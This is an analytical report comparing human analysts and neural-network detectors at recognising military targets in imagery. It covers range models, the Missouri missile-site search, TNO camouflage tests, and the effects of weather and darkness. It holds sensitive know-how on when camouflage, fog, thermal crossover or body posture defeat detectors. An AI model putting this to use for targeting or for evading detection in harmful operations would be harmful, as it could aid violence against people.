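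Valeton and Bijl compared their observers' results with the predictions of TARGAC, a US Army model from the Johnson family. On average, people recognised vehicles at 1.8 times the predicted distance. For individual vehicles and backgrounds, 95% of the ratios lay between 0.9 and 3.6. Multiplying the predictions by 1.8 would therefore correct the average but leave many individual predictions far off. To find out how well people would do on a particular set of images, it is necessary to test them on those images.

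### When observers disagree

These models predict a group's average performance, but individuals vary widely. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that researchers have largely neglected these differences. In a 1969 experiment on recognising letters and numbers, individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%. Mazz later found that real observers varied much more than simulated ones that differed only by chance.

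Some of the disagreement comes from when observers choose to answer. Sjaardema and colleagues report that Valeton and Bijl's military observers tended to respond as soon as they saw something, while the civilians waited until they were certain. Timing also depended on the task. Valeton and Bijl's observers made most of their first recognition reports at the longest distances, where more of those reports were wrong. They spread their first identifications more evenly over the whole range, and these were about equally reliable at every distance. Presumably people will call a vague shape a tank, but wait until they can see more detail before calling it a T-72.

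If two good analysts are each right 84% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right about the same picture in 71% of cases (0.84 × 0.84). They will disagree in the other 29%, except when they occasionally pick the same wrong name. In practice they will probably disagree less often, because both will tend to fail on the same difficult pictures and may make the same mistake. A second analyst's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially if both learned from the same training pictures.

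### Searching against the clock

In the identification tests every picture contained a vehicle, and the soldiers only had to name it. An analyst often has to find it first. Lawson, Cassidy and Ratches added search time to the Johnson model in 1978. In their version, the average time to find a target in one field of view is 6.8 seconds divided by r, and the chance of having found it after t seconds is

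P(t) = P × (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where τ is that average time and P is the chance of success with unlimited time.

For a target with twice the line pairs needed for 50% detection, P is 94% and τ is 3.4 seconds. An observer has a 55% chance of finding it in three seconds and about 90% in ten. If the search area is ten fields of view wide, the average time τ is ten times as long, and the chance after ten seconds drops to 24%. The two cases roughly correspond to an expert who can study one image at leisure and a watch officer who has to cover a wide area and report quickly. The expert can also look up earlier pictures and other intelligence, which the formula does not account for.

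People search images unevenly. In a 1969 review that Sjaardema and colleagues summarise, Self noted that observers look too long at likely places, skip others and forget some areas altogether. They find targets in the middle of a picture sooner than those near the edge. Observers under pressure found targets faster than those under none, but they may also have reported more things that weren't targets, which speed alone doesn't show.

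A target's background can matter more than the sensor. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show two thermal images of the same hot vehicle in the same place. The vehicle is obvious in the first but hard to find in the second, because the surroundings have warmed up. They estimate that this kind of clutter can change the range at which people find a target by a factor of four.

They also explain why Johnson's single line pair for detection looks so low. In their search experiments, observers spotted something suspicious in a wide view and zoomed in to check. They typically had to do this three times before they found a target, even with a good imager and many targets present. The testers then credited the detection to the wide view. So one line pair is enough to make a trained person look more closely, but most of those closer looks reveal a false alarm.

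The effect of fatigue is harder to judge from these experiments because the researchers took care to prevent it. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs gave their soldiers rest periods, and a soldier who sees a vehicle in every picture has a reason to stay alert. Someone watching drone video may see nothing of interest for hours, and attention declines during a long watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A 90% score from rested soldiers is therefore better treated as an upper limit on accuracy during a night shift than as an estimate of it.

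### What 84% could mean

Suppose that the soldiers in Bloomberg's comparison had to identify tanks by type. By the standard Johnson curve, 84% success corresponds to about 9.9 line pairs on the target. By the same curve, they would have scored 98% on the same pictures if they had only needed to say "tank". At twice the distance, identification would have dropped to 30% by the Johnson curve, or to 55% if the flatter TTP curve is correct.

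The 84% may instead come from a test with clear pictures and a fixed list of vehicles. Then it is close to the 90% that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's best trained groups reached, and better images would hardly have raised it. Or the soldiers may have had to choose between "tank" and "not a tank", where guessing would get half the answers right if both were equally common. If they were searching for targets, the 1978 model predicts about 84% for someone who has seven or eight seconds to find a fairly clear target in a single field of view, and 94% with unlimited time.

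Each of these readings implies a different standard for the software, so a fair comparison has to give people and software the same images and the same task.

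## What happens when people and software are given the same images?

Zhang, Martino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* that researchers often compare AI models with one another but rarely ask whether AI is better than humans, and under what conditions.

Two groups have tested people and software on the same military scenes. At the University of Missouri, students searched satellite images of China for missile sites, some with a neural network's help and some without. The network found nearly every site but also flagged about 2,000 places that had none. People could dismiss each of these false alarms in about a second. At the Dutch institute TNO, people and a neural network looked for the same camouflaged soldiers. The soldiers that people found hard to see were mostly hard for the network too, although it gave low scores to some that people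 spotted almost at once.

### What a fair comparison requires

In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, a study at TNO, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) shrank photographs from 6,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 666 so that the software would run faster, and showed observers pictures of about the same reduced size. This treats both sides equally, but an analyst at work would have opened the original, which has 36 times as many pixels. Using identical pictures shows who gets more out of a given picture, but a test of who would do the job better should let each side use the best picture it can handle.

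People and software also need to be scored against a ground truth that neither produced, choose from the same list of answers and have comparable time. Time is the hardest to equalise, because people usually find more when they look longer, while a program's results don't improve with waiting. Testers can allow for this by scoring people at several time limits. Preparation is rarely equal either. The Missouri students saw about 15 example pictures before they began, while the network trained on 4.5 million, nearly all of them rotated or shifted copies of a few hundred.

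A hit rate means little unless both sides raise false alarms equally often. Suppose that people find 84% of tanks and a program finds 60%, as in Bloomberg's comparison. Suppose also that the people wrongly call 16% of other vehicles tanks, and the program only 2%. (These two rates are invented.) Signal detection theory, a standard method for separating how well an observer can tell two things apart from how willing he is to say yes, combines the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F in one number:

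d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the people, d′ is 0.99 + 0.99, or about 2.0, and for the program it is 0.25 + 2.05, or 2.3. So the program is better at telling tanks from other vehicles. If its user lowered the threshold until it also raised false alarms on 16% of other vehicles, it would find about 91% of the tanks. With other false alarm rates, the same 84% and 60% could mean that people were far ahead. (The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, which is only an approximation for real observers and detectors.)

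Outsiders can check these conditions only if the testers report them. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, complain that machine learning has had no agreed method for measuring human performance in such comparisons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, covers chemical and biological tests of AI models, but its questions suit imagery just as well. Under it, testers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Testers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment.

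### The missile sites of south-east China

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes the Missouri experiment. A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post, and the sites in the study were less than about 250 metres across. The search area was 94,000 square kilometres of land on the coast opposite Taiwan, divided into ten squares. A public list showed 14 missile sites in the area, with none in three of the squares.

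Three undergraduates searched the whole area by eye. They had each spent between 500 and 900 hours mapping features from satellite images, and their supervisor considered them well above average, but they knew nothing about missile sites. They got an hour's briefing, the example pictures and a page of advice. They worked separately and recorded their own hours.

The network trained on images of 94 sites elsewhere in China and 376 places five kilometres away from them, along with rotated, mirrored and shifted copies of those images. It then examined the search area in 19.7 million overlapping windows, each 256 metres wide and 64 metres from the next. It scored 9,278 of them at 99% or higher. A second program merged neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate sites and discarded any detection that stood alone.

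Four people who had never analysed satellite images went through the candidates one by one on a web page and pressed a key to accept or reject each. Two others with at least 1,000 hours of experience did the same.

| Searchers | Sites found, of 16 | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students, by eye | 15, 12 and 14 | 0, 2 and 0 | 76.8, 61.5 and 41.5 hours |
| Four novices, reviewing candidates | 15, 15, 11 and 14 | 1, 1, 1 and 0 | 34.9, 49.5, 45.0 and 39.9 minutes |
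| Two experienced reviewers | 15 and 15 | 0 and 0 | 26.5 and 59.4 minutes |
| The software's candidate list, unreviewed | 15 | about 2,060 | about 13 hours of processing |

The total is 16 because the students found two sites that were not on the public list. The average F1 score was 90.0% for the students and 89.9% for the novices. Marcum and colleagues conclude that the software let complete novices match people with about 700 hours of experience.

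The match between the two groups is less exact than the decimals suggest, because with 16 sites, each one is worth about six percentage points of a person's recall. Individual recall ranged from 75% to 94% among the students and from 69% to 94% among the novices, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten points between the groups. It does show that the novices weren't dramatically worse, which is remarkable given how little time they spent.

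The last row of the table is a rough estimate of how the software would have scored by itself, based on counts from Marcum and colleagues, who did not score it separately. If the network had reported every candidate as a missile site, its recall would have been 94%, equal to the best student's, and its precision would have been 0.7%. The same network had an average accuracy of 98.2% on held-out test pictures, but those tests had one missile site for every four empty places, while almost every window in the search area was empty.

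That row is a little unfair to the software, because the researchers set it to produce a list for people to check. They ranked the candidates by strength, and a stricter cutoff would have removed many false ones. But they don't report how high the real sites ranked, so we can't tell how many the software would have found if it had been allowed only one or two false alarms, as the students were.

### What each side missed

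The students and the software missed different sites. Five of the students' seven misses were in the square that contains the city of Guangzhou. They spent longer on this square than on any other, 11.3 hours on average, but made only seven of twelve possible detections (three students searching for the same four sites). All six reviewers accepted all four sites. A launch site in a crowded landscape may be easy to overlook in a long search but easy to recognise once a program has put a box around it. Another possible explanation is that the students began with this square, while they were still learning.

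The software missed a site that all three students had found. The network had recognised it with a score of 99.999%, but it detected nothing in the neighbouring windows, so the second program discarded the site as a stray detection. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a test records, and competence, which is what a person or machine can do. In this case the network was competent, but the system as a whole failed. A user would miss the site whether the network or the merging rule was at fault, but here the remedy is to change the merging rule, and more training pictures would not help.

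One of the two new sites had its pads in a half-ring that matched none of the more than 100 known Chinese sites. The network flagged the site even though it had not been trained on that layout. One of the four novices then rejected it. The group rejected a real site only five times out of 60, and four of those rejections came from this novice.

They were extremely good at rejecting false candidates. Each person reviewed about 2,060 of them, at an average of 1.2 seconds per candidate, and wrongly accepted at most one. All three wrong acceptances were in the same square, which had no missile sites, so three people quite possibly mistook the same object for a missile site. If so, a majority vote among the four would have confirmed the mistake.

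The experiment falls short of a fair comparison in several other ways. The students could switch between several layers of satellite imagery, while the software worked from one. The software also skipped 5,120 square kilometres where the images were too coarse, though no known site was there. One of the experienced reviewers had co-written the study and prepared the briefing from the public list that contained the 14 answers. The ground truth comes from that list and the searchers' own finds, so the counts would omit any site that was missing from the list and that everyone overlooked. Marcum and colleagues are extremely confident that there are only 16 sites, because so many people searched the area. The students' search supports that argument strongly because they saw everything, but the reviewers' search supports it less because they saw only what the software had picked out.

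### Hours against minutes

The most quoted result is that the assisted search was 81 times faster. That figure compares the students' average of 57.2 hours, corrected for the skipped land, with the novices' 42.3 minutes. The 42 minutes are the time people spent reviewing the computer's candidates, though SpaceNews reported them as the computer's search time.

The computer took about 13 hours to process the area on four graphics processors. With the review included, the assisted search lasted nearly 14 hours, about a quarter of the time one student needed. Cutting up and loading the images took another eight hours for a full square. If one server prepared the ten squares one after another, that step alone could have taken longer than a student's search. Training the network took another 23 hours but only has to be done once.

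The factor of 81 measures labour, which is the right measure for an agency short of analysts. A commander waiting for an answer cares more about elapsed time, and ten students working at the same time could have covered the area in about six hours. The software saves more labour in total if the agency repeats the search every month, because each search takes 57 hours of work without the software and 42 minutes with it.

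Processing has become much faster since 2017. Lockheed Martin's GATR searched Pennsylvania for wells at about nine times the Missouri system's speed, with one graphics processor instead of four. But Chern and colleagues did not ask anyone to search Pennsylvania by eye, so they did not measure how many wells a person would have missed.

The Missouri group has also changed its method. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) use networks to detect a site's component objects, then combine the detections according to their positions. This is closer to how analysts look for a signature, since a launch pad alone is not enough to identify a site.

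### Camouflaged soldiers in the Netherlands

The TNO researchers wanted to know whether software could replace human observers in camouflage tests, which are slow and expensive. For this purpose, targets that are hard for people to detect must also be hard for the software to detect, but the software doesn't have to be better than people overall.

Van der Burg and colleagues used YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector already trained to recognise everyday things such as people, trains and cats. They measured how visible a soldier was to the software by its confidence that the picture contained a person. For human observers, they measured how long it took to find the soldier, and also his conspicuity, which is how far to the side of him an observer could look and still make him out as a person.

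In the main experiment, researchers pasted the figure of a man into two photographs, one of dunes and bushes and one of Amsterdam. His suit had colours taken from one of the two scenes and was either plain or covered in a fractal pattern, with blotches of many sizes like those in natural textures. Six observers each saw 64 of these pictures four times. None had a military background, and two had co-written the study.

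Largely the same pictures were difficult for the network and the observers. The network's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.76 with human conspicuity, where 1 means perfect agreement in rank order and 0 means none. Its correlation with search time was −0.65, negative because people found soldiers faster when the network's confidence was higher. The two human measures correlated with each other not much more strongly, at −0.84. The network and the observers also both had more trouble with a suit that matched its surroundings. In the dunes, people took 0.88 seconds to find the man in dune colours and 0.67 seconds to find him in city colours.

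These results do not show whether the observers or the network were more accurate. The observers pointed to the wrong place only four times in 1,536 trials, but they knew that every picture contained exactly one man. He also stood in only eight places per scene, so observers who had seen him there a dozen times could learn where to look, while the network could not learn from one picture to the next. The experiment also could not compare false alarms, because the observers were never tested on an empty picture. The network's threshold was set at 0.0001, so even a very low confidence score counted as a detection. Still, it never mistook anything else for a person in a preliminary test with the same two scenes, which is impressive, although two scenes are a very small sample.

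The network's results differed from people's when soldiers were at close range. For most suits, the network's confidence fell as the soldier got smaller in the image. With the fractal pattern in dune colours, its confidence was low when he was near, and in the city scene it rose as he moved away. Van der Burg and colleagues suspect that up close the dark blotches spoiled the human shape by making an arm or another body part look missing, and that at a distance the blotches blurred together. People recognise a person from smaller fragments, and the pattern did not fool them in the same way. In the city scene, they had more trouble with suits in city colours.

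Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that human bias can distort how such comparisons are interpreted. People tend to assume that a nearby soldier is easier to recognise, because extra detail nearly always helps them, but it can reduce the accuracy of a network that relies on the whole outline. A tester who sorted pictures into "easy" and "hard" by eye would probably put this soldier in the wrong group for that network.

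Another TNO study also found that the useful details change with distance. In *Evolving camouflage*, Van der Burg, Toet and Hogervorst (2023) had a program improve camouflage colours over many generations and checked the results with human observers. At some distances the face and legs seemed to matter most for detection, and at others the silhouette did.

The 2025 study ended with a more realistic test, using film of a man in Dutch woodland camouflage and a helmet walking through a wood. The network processed 950 frames separately and detected him in the great majority. It missed him when he squatted, and its confidence dropped when he knelt or stood partly behind a tree, all positions that soldiers take to avoid being seen.

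The six observers looked at 14 frames from the film, for which the network's confidence ranged from 0.26 to 0.97. On average, they took between half a second and three-quarters of a second to find the man in each frame. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would have discarded at least one frame in which people saw him almost immediately. The sample included no frames in which the network had missed the man altogether, so the observers were not tested on its worst failures. It also included no frames that were hard for people, so it does not show whether the network would find a man whom people overlook.

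*Measuring the dynamics of camouflage in natural scenes using convolutional neural networks* (Van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet, 2022), an earlier paper on part of this work, claimed that the network's predictions for a soldier crossing a rural scene agreed closely with human judgment. The figures in the 2025 article show weaker agreement. For the film, the correlation with conspicuity was 0.58, and the correlation with search time was too weak to distinguish from chance. With 14 frames and such short search times, the search-time result is weak evidence either way.

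### Other sensors, newer software and professional analysts

Both experiments used ordinary daylight pictures. Zhang and colleagues instead used thermal images and near-infrared images, which record reflected light just beyond the visible range. They asked people to find distant landmarks among buildings, trees and clouds, and fitted the answers to the Army's Targeting Task Performance curve. This method gives a range for each level of success, so two observers, or an observer and a program, can be compared by the distance at which each still succeeds. A percentage score is harder to compare because it depends heavily on how many distant targets the tester included. The researchers found so few published ranges for AI detectors that they had to use a detector of their own. The experiment would also need to be repeated with vehicles, which, unlike landmarks, can move.

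The software in these experiments is no longer current. Marcum and colleagues' network is nine years old. Van der Burg and colleagues list several later versions of YOLO that are better at detecting people who are camouflaged or partly hidden, and they accept that other detectors may well outperform humans. A current detector might find the squatting soldier. The human results should stay valid for longer, since eyesight has not changed.

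None of the 15 people in the two studies was a serving imagery analyst. The closest was one of the experienced Missouri reviewers, who had recently left active duty and had done at least 1,000 hours of imagery work, but had no formal training in it. He accepted every real site the software showed him and no false ones. A professional searching by eye might do better than the students, particularly with earlier pictures of the same places to compare. It is hard to guess how much better, because the best student already found 15 of the 16 sites.

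The two studies also tested only detectors that draw boxes or score small windows. A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written question and replies in words, needs a slightly different test. If it answers yes or no, it produces one hit rate and one false alarm rate, as an analyst does. The wording of the question works like a threshold, because "Could this be a tank?" will probably get more yeses than "Is this definitely a tank?". A tester should therefore fix the wording in advance and ask the analysts the same question. The tester should also avoid well-known satellite pictures, because the model's training data may include them, along with captions that give the answer.

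## How do snow, cloud, fog and darkness change the comparison?

Bad weather lowers recognition scores in two ways. The sensor receives less information, which hurts both people and software. The images also look unlike the ones the software trained on, which hurts the software further. Training can fix this second problem, but it can't recover information the sensor never received.

An experiment on photographs of everyday objects suggests how large the second loss can be. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on photographs covered with uniform noise, a random grain over the whole picture. A network trained on eight other distortions put only 11 to 14% of them in the right one of 16 categories, where guessing would get about 6% right. A network of the same design trained on uniform noise scored above 70%. The noisy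 pictures therefore still held enough information to identify most of the objects, and more than 55 percentage points of the first network's shortfall came from unfamiliarity with the noise.

The 30% that York reports for Maven in snow reflects both the software's unfamiliarity with such pictures and the information missing from them, in unknown proportions. Unfamiliarity probably explains a good part of the loss, because the software's scores in Ukraine began to recover after retraining, which would have helped little if the pictures had simply contained too little information.

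### What haze and fog do to contrast

Contrast is the difference in brightness between a target and its background, as a share of the background's brightness. Haze and fog reduce it because small droplets and dust scatter some of the target's light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it. Over a distance R, the contrast C0 that the target has close up shrinks to

C = C0 · exp(−σR), with σ = 3.912/V.

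Here σ is the strength of the scattering and absorption per kilometre, and V is the visibility, the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. The constant 3.912 is the natural logarithm of 50. The table gives the results for a vehicle two kilometres away. Its last column applies the US Army's Targeting Task Performance curve to a soldier who would identify 80% of vehicles in perfectly clear air.

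| Visibility | Contrast left at 2 km | Vehicles identified, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly clear | 100% | 80% |
| 10 km | 46% | 63% |
| 4 km | 14% | 38% |
| 2 km | 2% | 12% |

The Army's metric uses the square root of contrast, so cutting contrast to 46% leaves at most 68% of the resolved cycles. Real scores would be lower than those in the last column because the faintest details vanish. The drop from 80% to 63% happens on a day that most people would call slightly hazy.

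One advantage of software in poor visibility is that it can measure and amplify differences in brightness that a person may overlook. Suppose a tank and the field behind it differ in clear air by 100 of the 256 grey levels in a digital picture. At 4 km visibility the difference falls to 14 levels, which a program can still amplify. At 2 km visibility it falls to two levels. The sensor's own noise may be that large, and amplifying the picture amplifies the noise too.

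The formula is exact only for a background as bright as the sky at the horizon. Scattered daylight reduces contrast more against darker ground. If the ground is half as bright as the horizon and visibility is 10 km, about 30% of the contrast remains at 2 km, instead of the 46% the formula gives.

The viewing direction also matters, because fog reduces contrast only along the part of the line of sight that passes through it. By the simple formula, if a fog layer is 200 metres deep with 2 km visibility, a lorry seen from a satellite directly overhead keeps 68% of its contrast. A drone looking down at a shallow 10 degrees looks through more than a kilometre of the same fog, and the lorry keeps about 11%. Predicting how bad the picture will be therefore requires the camera's position as well as the reported visibility.

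### Snow, cloud, rain and darkness

Snow on the ground changes the background but leaves the air clear, so the contrast law explains little of its effect. A vehicle slightly darker than a brown field looks very dark against white, which should make it easier to find. But snow lying on the vehicle breaks up its outline, and under an overcast sky the vehicle casts almost no shadow. Snow also buries old tracks and makes fresh ones stand out, so an analyst can follow the fresh tracks to a vehicle that is itself hard to see, but a detector that examines one small window at a time can't. Whether snow reduces people's accuracy as much as software's probably depends on whether the vehicle has moved since the snow fell.

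Thick cloud completely blocks visible light and heat radiation, so neither analysts nor software can use them to see targets below. When cloud is thin or broken, the software may also react to the cloud itself and to its shadow on the ground.

Rain streaks the image, leaves drops on the lens and darkens surfaces. It also cools vehicles and the ground towards the same temperature, which weakens the contrast in a thermal image. On dry days, metal warms and cools faster than soil, so a parked vehicle and the ground typically reach the same temperature twice a day, some time after sunrise and again around sunset, and the contrast disappears. A cold tank may not be visible at these times, though a running engine still is.

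Thermal cameras see through haze better than ordinary cameras do, because haze particles are much smaller than the wavelengths thermal cameras record. Fog droplets are about as large as those wavelengths or larger, so in thick fog the advantage mostly disappears.

Over hot ground, pockets of air at different temperatures bend light by different amounts, so parts of the picture shift and blur independently and straight edges waver. A low sun causes glare and long shadows. An analyst can use the shadows to spot a gun barrel or judge a launcher's height, but if a program was trained on midday pictures, the shadows make the scene look different from its training data.

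Darkness reduces the number of photons that reach each pixel of a visible-light camera. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N of them on average, its count varies by about √N from one picture to the next. The variation is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100, which is visible as grain. Experiments that add random noise to pictures therefore roughly test how people and software cope with poor light.

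### What radar escapes

SAR's radio waves are centimetres long, so cloud droplets a few hundredths of a millimetre across hardly affect them. Heavy rain weakens and scatters the shorter radar wavelengths somewhat. In most weather that blocks a camera's view, SAR loses little information.

Weather also changes how a scene looks to radar. Wet soil reflects radar more strongly than dry soil. Dry snow is nearly transparent to radar, while melting snow absorbs much of the signal and makes open ground look dark. Wind moves branches and waves while the radar is still collecting echoes, which blurs them in the image. If a program was trained on radar images of vehicles on dry summer grass, the background during a thaw can therefore look different from anything in its training data, even though the radar is working perfectly.

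### Aerial pictures with weather added

He, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, tested eleven detectors on DOTA, a public collection of aerial pictures with 15 classes of object, including ships, planes, vehicles and tennis courts. The detectors were trained only on clean pictures. For the test, the researchers damaged the pictures in 19 ways, at five strengths each, and made a separate version with clouds pasted in from satellite images. The table shows average precision at an overlap of 0.5 for some of these conditions. The averages over the eleven detectors were calculated for this report from the paper's results.

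| Condition | Average score | Lowest and highest detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.4 | 68.4 and 76.7 |
| Clouds | 59.3 | 55.1 and 66.2 |
| Fog | 51.4 | 47.9 and 63.1 |
| Frost | 48.2 | 45.2 and 58.3 |
| Low contrast | 43.8 | 40.3 and 54.3 |
| Motion blur | 41.8 | 38.0 and 48.3 |
| Snow | 26.6 | 23.3 and 35.3 |
| Shot noise (poor light) | 20.5 | 18.2 and 24.6 |
| Zoom blur | 14.9 | 14.0 and 18.1 |

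Snow lowers the score more than any other weather condition, to little more than a third of its level on clean images. He and colleagues write that weather has a small effect compared with noise and blur, but their weather category includes extra brightness, which has little effect. The noise result suggests that darkness could be worse than any of the weather they tested, at least for an ordinary camera.

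The 26.6 for snow and the 30% reported for Maven measure different things. The simulated snow comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which defines it as falling snow that blocks the view, and frost as ice crystals on a lens or window. Neither puts snow on the ground or on a vehicle, which was presumably the main difficulty in Ukraine. A satellite would rarely photograph falling snow, because the cloud above would hide it.

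The cloud score of 59.3 probably understates how much cloud affects the objects it covers. It averages over covered and uncovered objects, and the detectors did almost exactly as well as before where the pasted clouds left the ground clear. The loss of a fifth is about what we would expect if clouds completely hid one object in five and didn't affect the rest. The detectors would do much worse than 59.3 on a lorry under a cloud. Cloud also reduced detection of small vehicles more than planes, and the detectors raised more false alarms in cloudy areas.

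The pasted clouds were also too small. The researchers cut them from ten Landsat 8 images, whose colour pixels are 30 metres wide, but cars are recognisable only in images with pixels of about a metre or less. Pasting therefore shrank a cloud bank 30 kilometres wide to fit over a few streets or fields. A real cloud would often have covered the whole picture or none of it.

Scores on clean pictures can be a poor guide to choosing a detector for fog. In this test, ReDet scored 76.7 on clean pictures and RoI Transformer scored 76.1, but in fog their scores were 63.1 and 49.2. ReDet recognises an object in the same way whichever direction it points, and He and colleagues think this makes it more robust in general.

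They also replaced RoI Transformer's standard backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, with ConvNeXt-T, which is about the same size. This lowered the clean score by one point but raised the snow score from 26.5 to 37.0, so choosing a system by its clean score can mean choosing the one that does worse in snow.

*Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) describes similar errors in drone pictures taken from high altitude in dense fog, where an object's features blur so much that the software confuses background structures with targets. These errors are false alarms, so recall for fog would not measure them.

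None of these studies had people search the same pictures, so they show how much accuracy software loses in bad weather, but not whether it loses more than an analyst would.

### The same distortions for people and networks

The experiments that include people mostly use simpler distortions and pictures of everyday objects. Low contrast imitates haze fairly well, and noise does the same for poor light. Blur resembles turbulence or a badly focused lens.

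Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people on a crowdsourcing website to tell ten breeds of dog apart. People averaged 92.9% accuracy on clean pictures, about the same as the three networks. When the researchers blurred the pictures or added noise, people did much better than the networks. Training the networks on blurred or noisy pictures narrowed the gap, but it remained large. Noise hurt the networks more than blur did, while people had more trouble with blur.

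The 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three standard networks on images distorted in twelve ways, using nearly 83,000 answers from observers in a laboratory. People were more accurate on nearly all the distortions, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise and blur. Under strong noise, one network labelled almost every image a bottle, an error that an analyst would notice after seeing the same label repeated.

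The two studies disagree about networks trained directly on a distortion. Geirhos and colleagues' networks beat people on it by a wide margin, whereas Dodge and Karam's stayed well behind. Two differences in method could explain this. Dodge and Karam had only 250 training pictures for their ten breeds, while Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures. Dodge and Karam also let people study each picture for as long as they liked, with the example pictures at hand. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise to stop further processing in the brain.

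The short exposure makes sense for a study of vision, because the networks also process a picture in a single pass. But it doesn't represent intelligence work well, because an analyst has seconds or minutes to look and can zoom in, change the contrast and pull up last week's picture. The tests therefore compare the networks only with what people can recognize at a glance.

The gap between people and models on altered pictures had narrowed a good deal by 2021. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 observers on 17 sets of such pictures. An ordinary network, ResNet-50, averaged 55.9% accuracy. The best model, Noisy Student, averaged 82.9%, well ahead of the observers. Models beat people on 12 of the sets, including low contrast and uniform noise. People still did better on blurred pictures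 and on four sets, such as silhouettes and sketches, that removed or falsified an object's texture.

Most of the improvement came from more training data. Noisy Student, for example, used 300 million pictures. Large training sets may teach a network to recognise objects more reliably in poor conditions, or they may contain so many dim, grey and hazy pictures that few test conditions are new to it. Geirhos and colleagues concede that CLIP, one of their models, was probably trained on some low-contrast pictures. The second explanation is less encouraging for military use, because the internet has plenty of pictures of foggy streets but very few thermal images of self-propelled guns in snow.

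People and programs with equal scores also didn't necessarily get the same pictures wrong. The researchers measured this with error consistency, which is how often a person and a program both get a picture right or both get it wrong, corrected for chance in the same way as the soldiers' scores were for guessing. If a person and a program are each right 70% of the time, they will agree on 58% of pictures by chance alone. If they actually agree on 70%, the error consistency is 0.29. CLIP had the highest value of the 52 models, 0.28. An analyst therefore can't judge from his own difficulty with a murky picture whether the software will get it right.

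A later comparison is less favourable to the machines. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses answers collected online from 7,718 people for 14 distortions, including frost, again with exposures of 200 milliseconds. Earlier tests had used a few fixed strengths of each distortion, but this one covered the whole range from undamaged to unrecognisable, measured by how much visual information was left. No model matched people over the whole range, and the few that did better than people did so only narrowly and only at certain strengths.

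They calculate their main score, which is easy to misread, by dividing people's average lead over the model by people's average accuracy and subtracting the result from 1. If people average 60% across the range and a model trails them by nine points, it scores 0.85. The score gives no credit for strengths at which the model leads, so a model can't make up for a failure in heavy frost by doing unusually well in light frost. That seems right for a sensor that has to work in whatever weather occurs.

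Such measurements can also set a standard for accepting a system. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) derives requirements from experiments in which 2,000 people recognised cars in altered pictures. One requirement for frost is that the software's labels stay consistent, whether or not they are correct. Adding frost should not reduce the share of pictures that keep the label the software gave them before, up to a visual change of 0.91 on a scale where 1 means that nothing recognisable is left. An army could write the same kind of requirement for vehicles in snow, but it would first have to test its own analysts on such pictures.

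The laboratory results don't settle whether software falls further behind people in bad weather. They weaken the assumption that it does in haze and poor light, where by 2021 large models were more accurate than people who saw an image only briefly. The assumption held longer for blur. There are no measurements of both software and people for snow cover, cloud or thermal crossover.

### Training, restoration and extra sensors

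The obvious remedy is to train on bad-weather pictures, but developers rarely have enough of them, so they make their own. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how researchers turned clear street photographs into foggy ones with the Koschmieder model, which follows the contrast law and fades each point according to its distance. Adding fog to a satellite picture is easier because everything in it is at nearly the same distance.

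Checking whether the artificial fog was good enough is harder, because one widely used collection of real foggy street scenes has only 101 pictures. If a program handled 70% of them correctly, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%, and many claimed improvements are smaller than that range.

The alternative is to clean up the picture first and then run an ordinary detector. Earlier work reviewed in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that removing haze gives only limited gains, and that training on bad weather generally works better than restoration. This fits the distinction between the two losses, because restoration adds no information about the scene and can only make the picture look more familiar. It may also leave traces that the detector hasn't seen before. Cleaned pictures may still help analysts, who can't be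 retrained quickly.

The noise experiment showed a limit of training on damaged images, since networks that had learned one kind of random grain failed on another that looks much the same to a person. If weather behaves similarly, a detector trained on fog may not work in dust or smoke. Such training can also reduce accuracy in good weather, a trade-off that *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) examines for software that detects drones. Dodge and Karam guarded against this loss by leaving half of the training pictures undamaged. *Augmentation of Atmospheric Turbulence Effects on Thermal Adapted Object Detection Models* (2022) uses a similar mixture of disturbed and undisturbed thermal images.

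A more ambitious approach is to change how the network learns, so that it can handle weather it wasn't trained on. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated a child's developing eyesight by training networks first on blurred, faint and nearly colourless pictures, then on gradually sharper ones. This made the networks rely more on shape than ordinary networks, which rely heavily on texture. At high strengths of simulated rain and snow, they were about twice as accurate as a normally trained network, and on blurred pictures their accuracy came close to that of humans.

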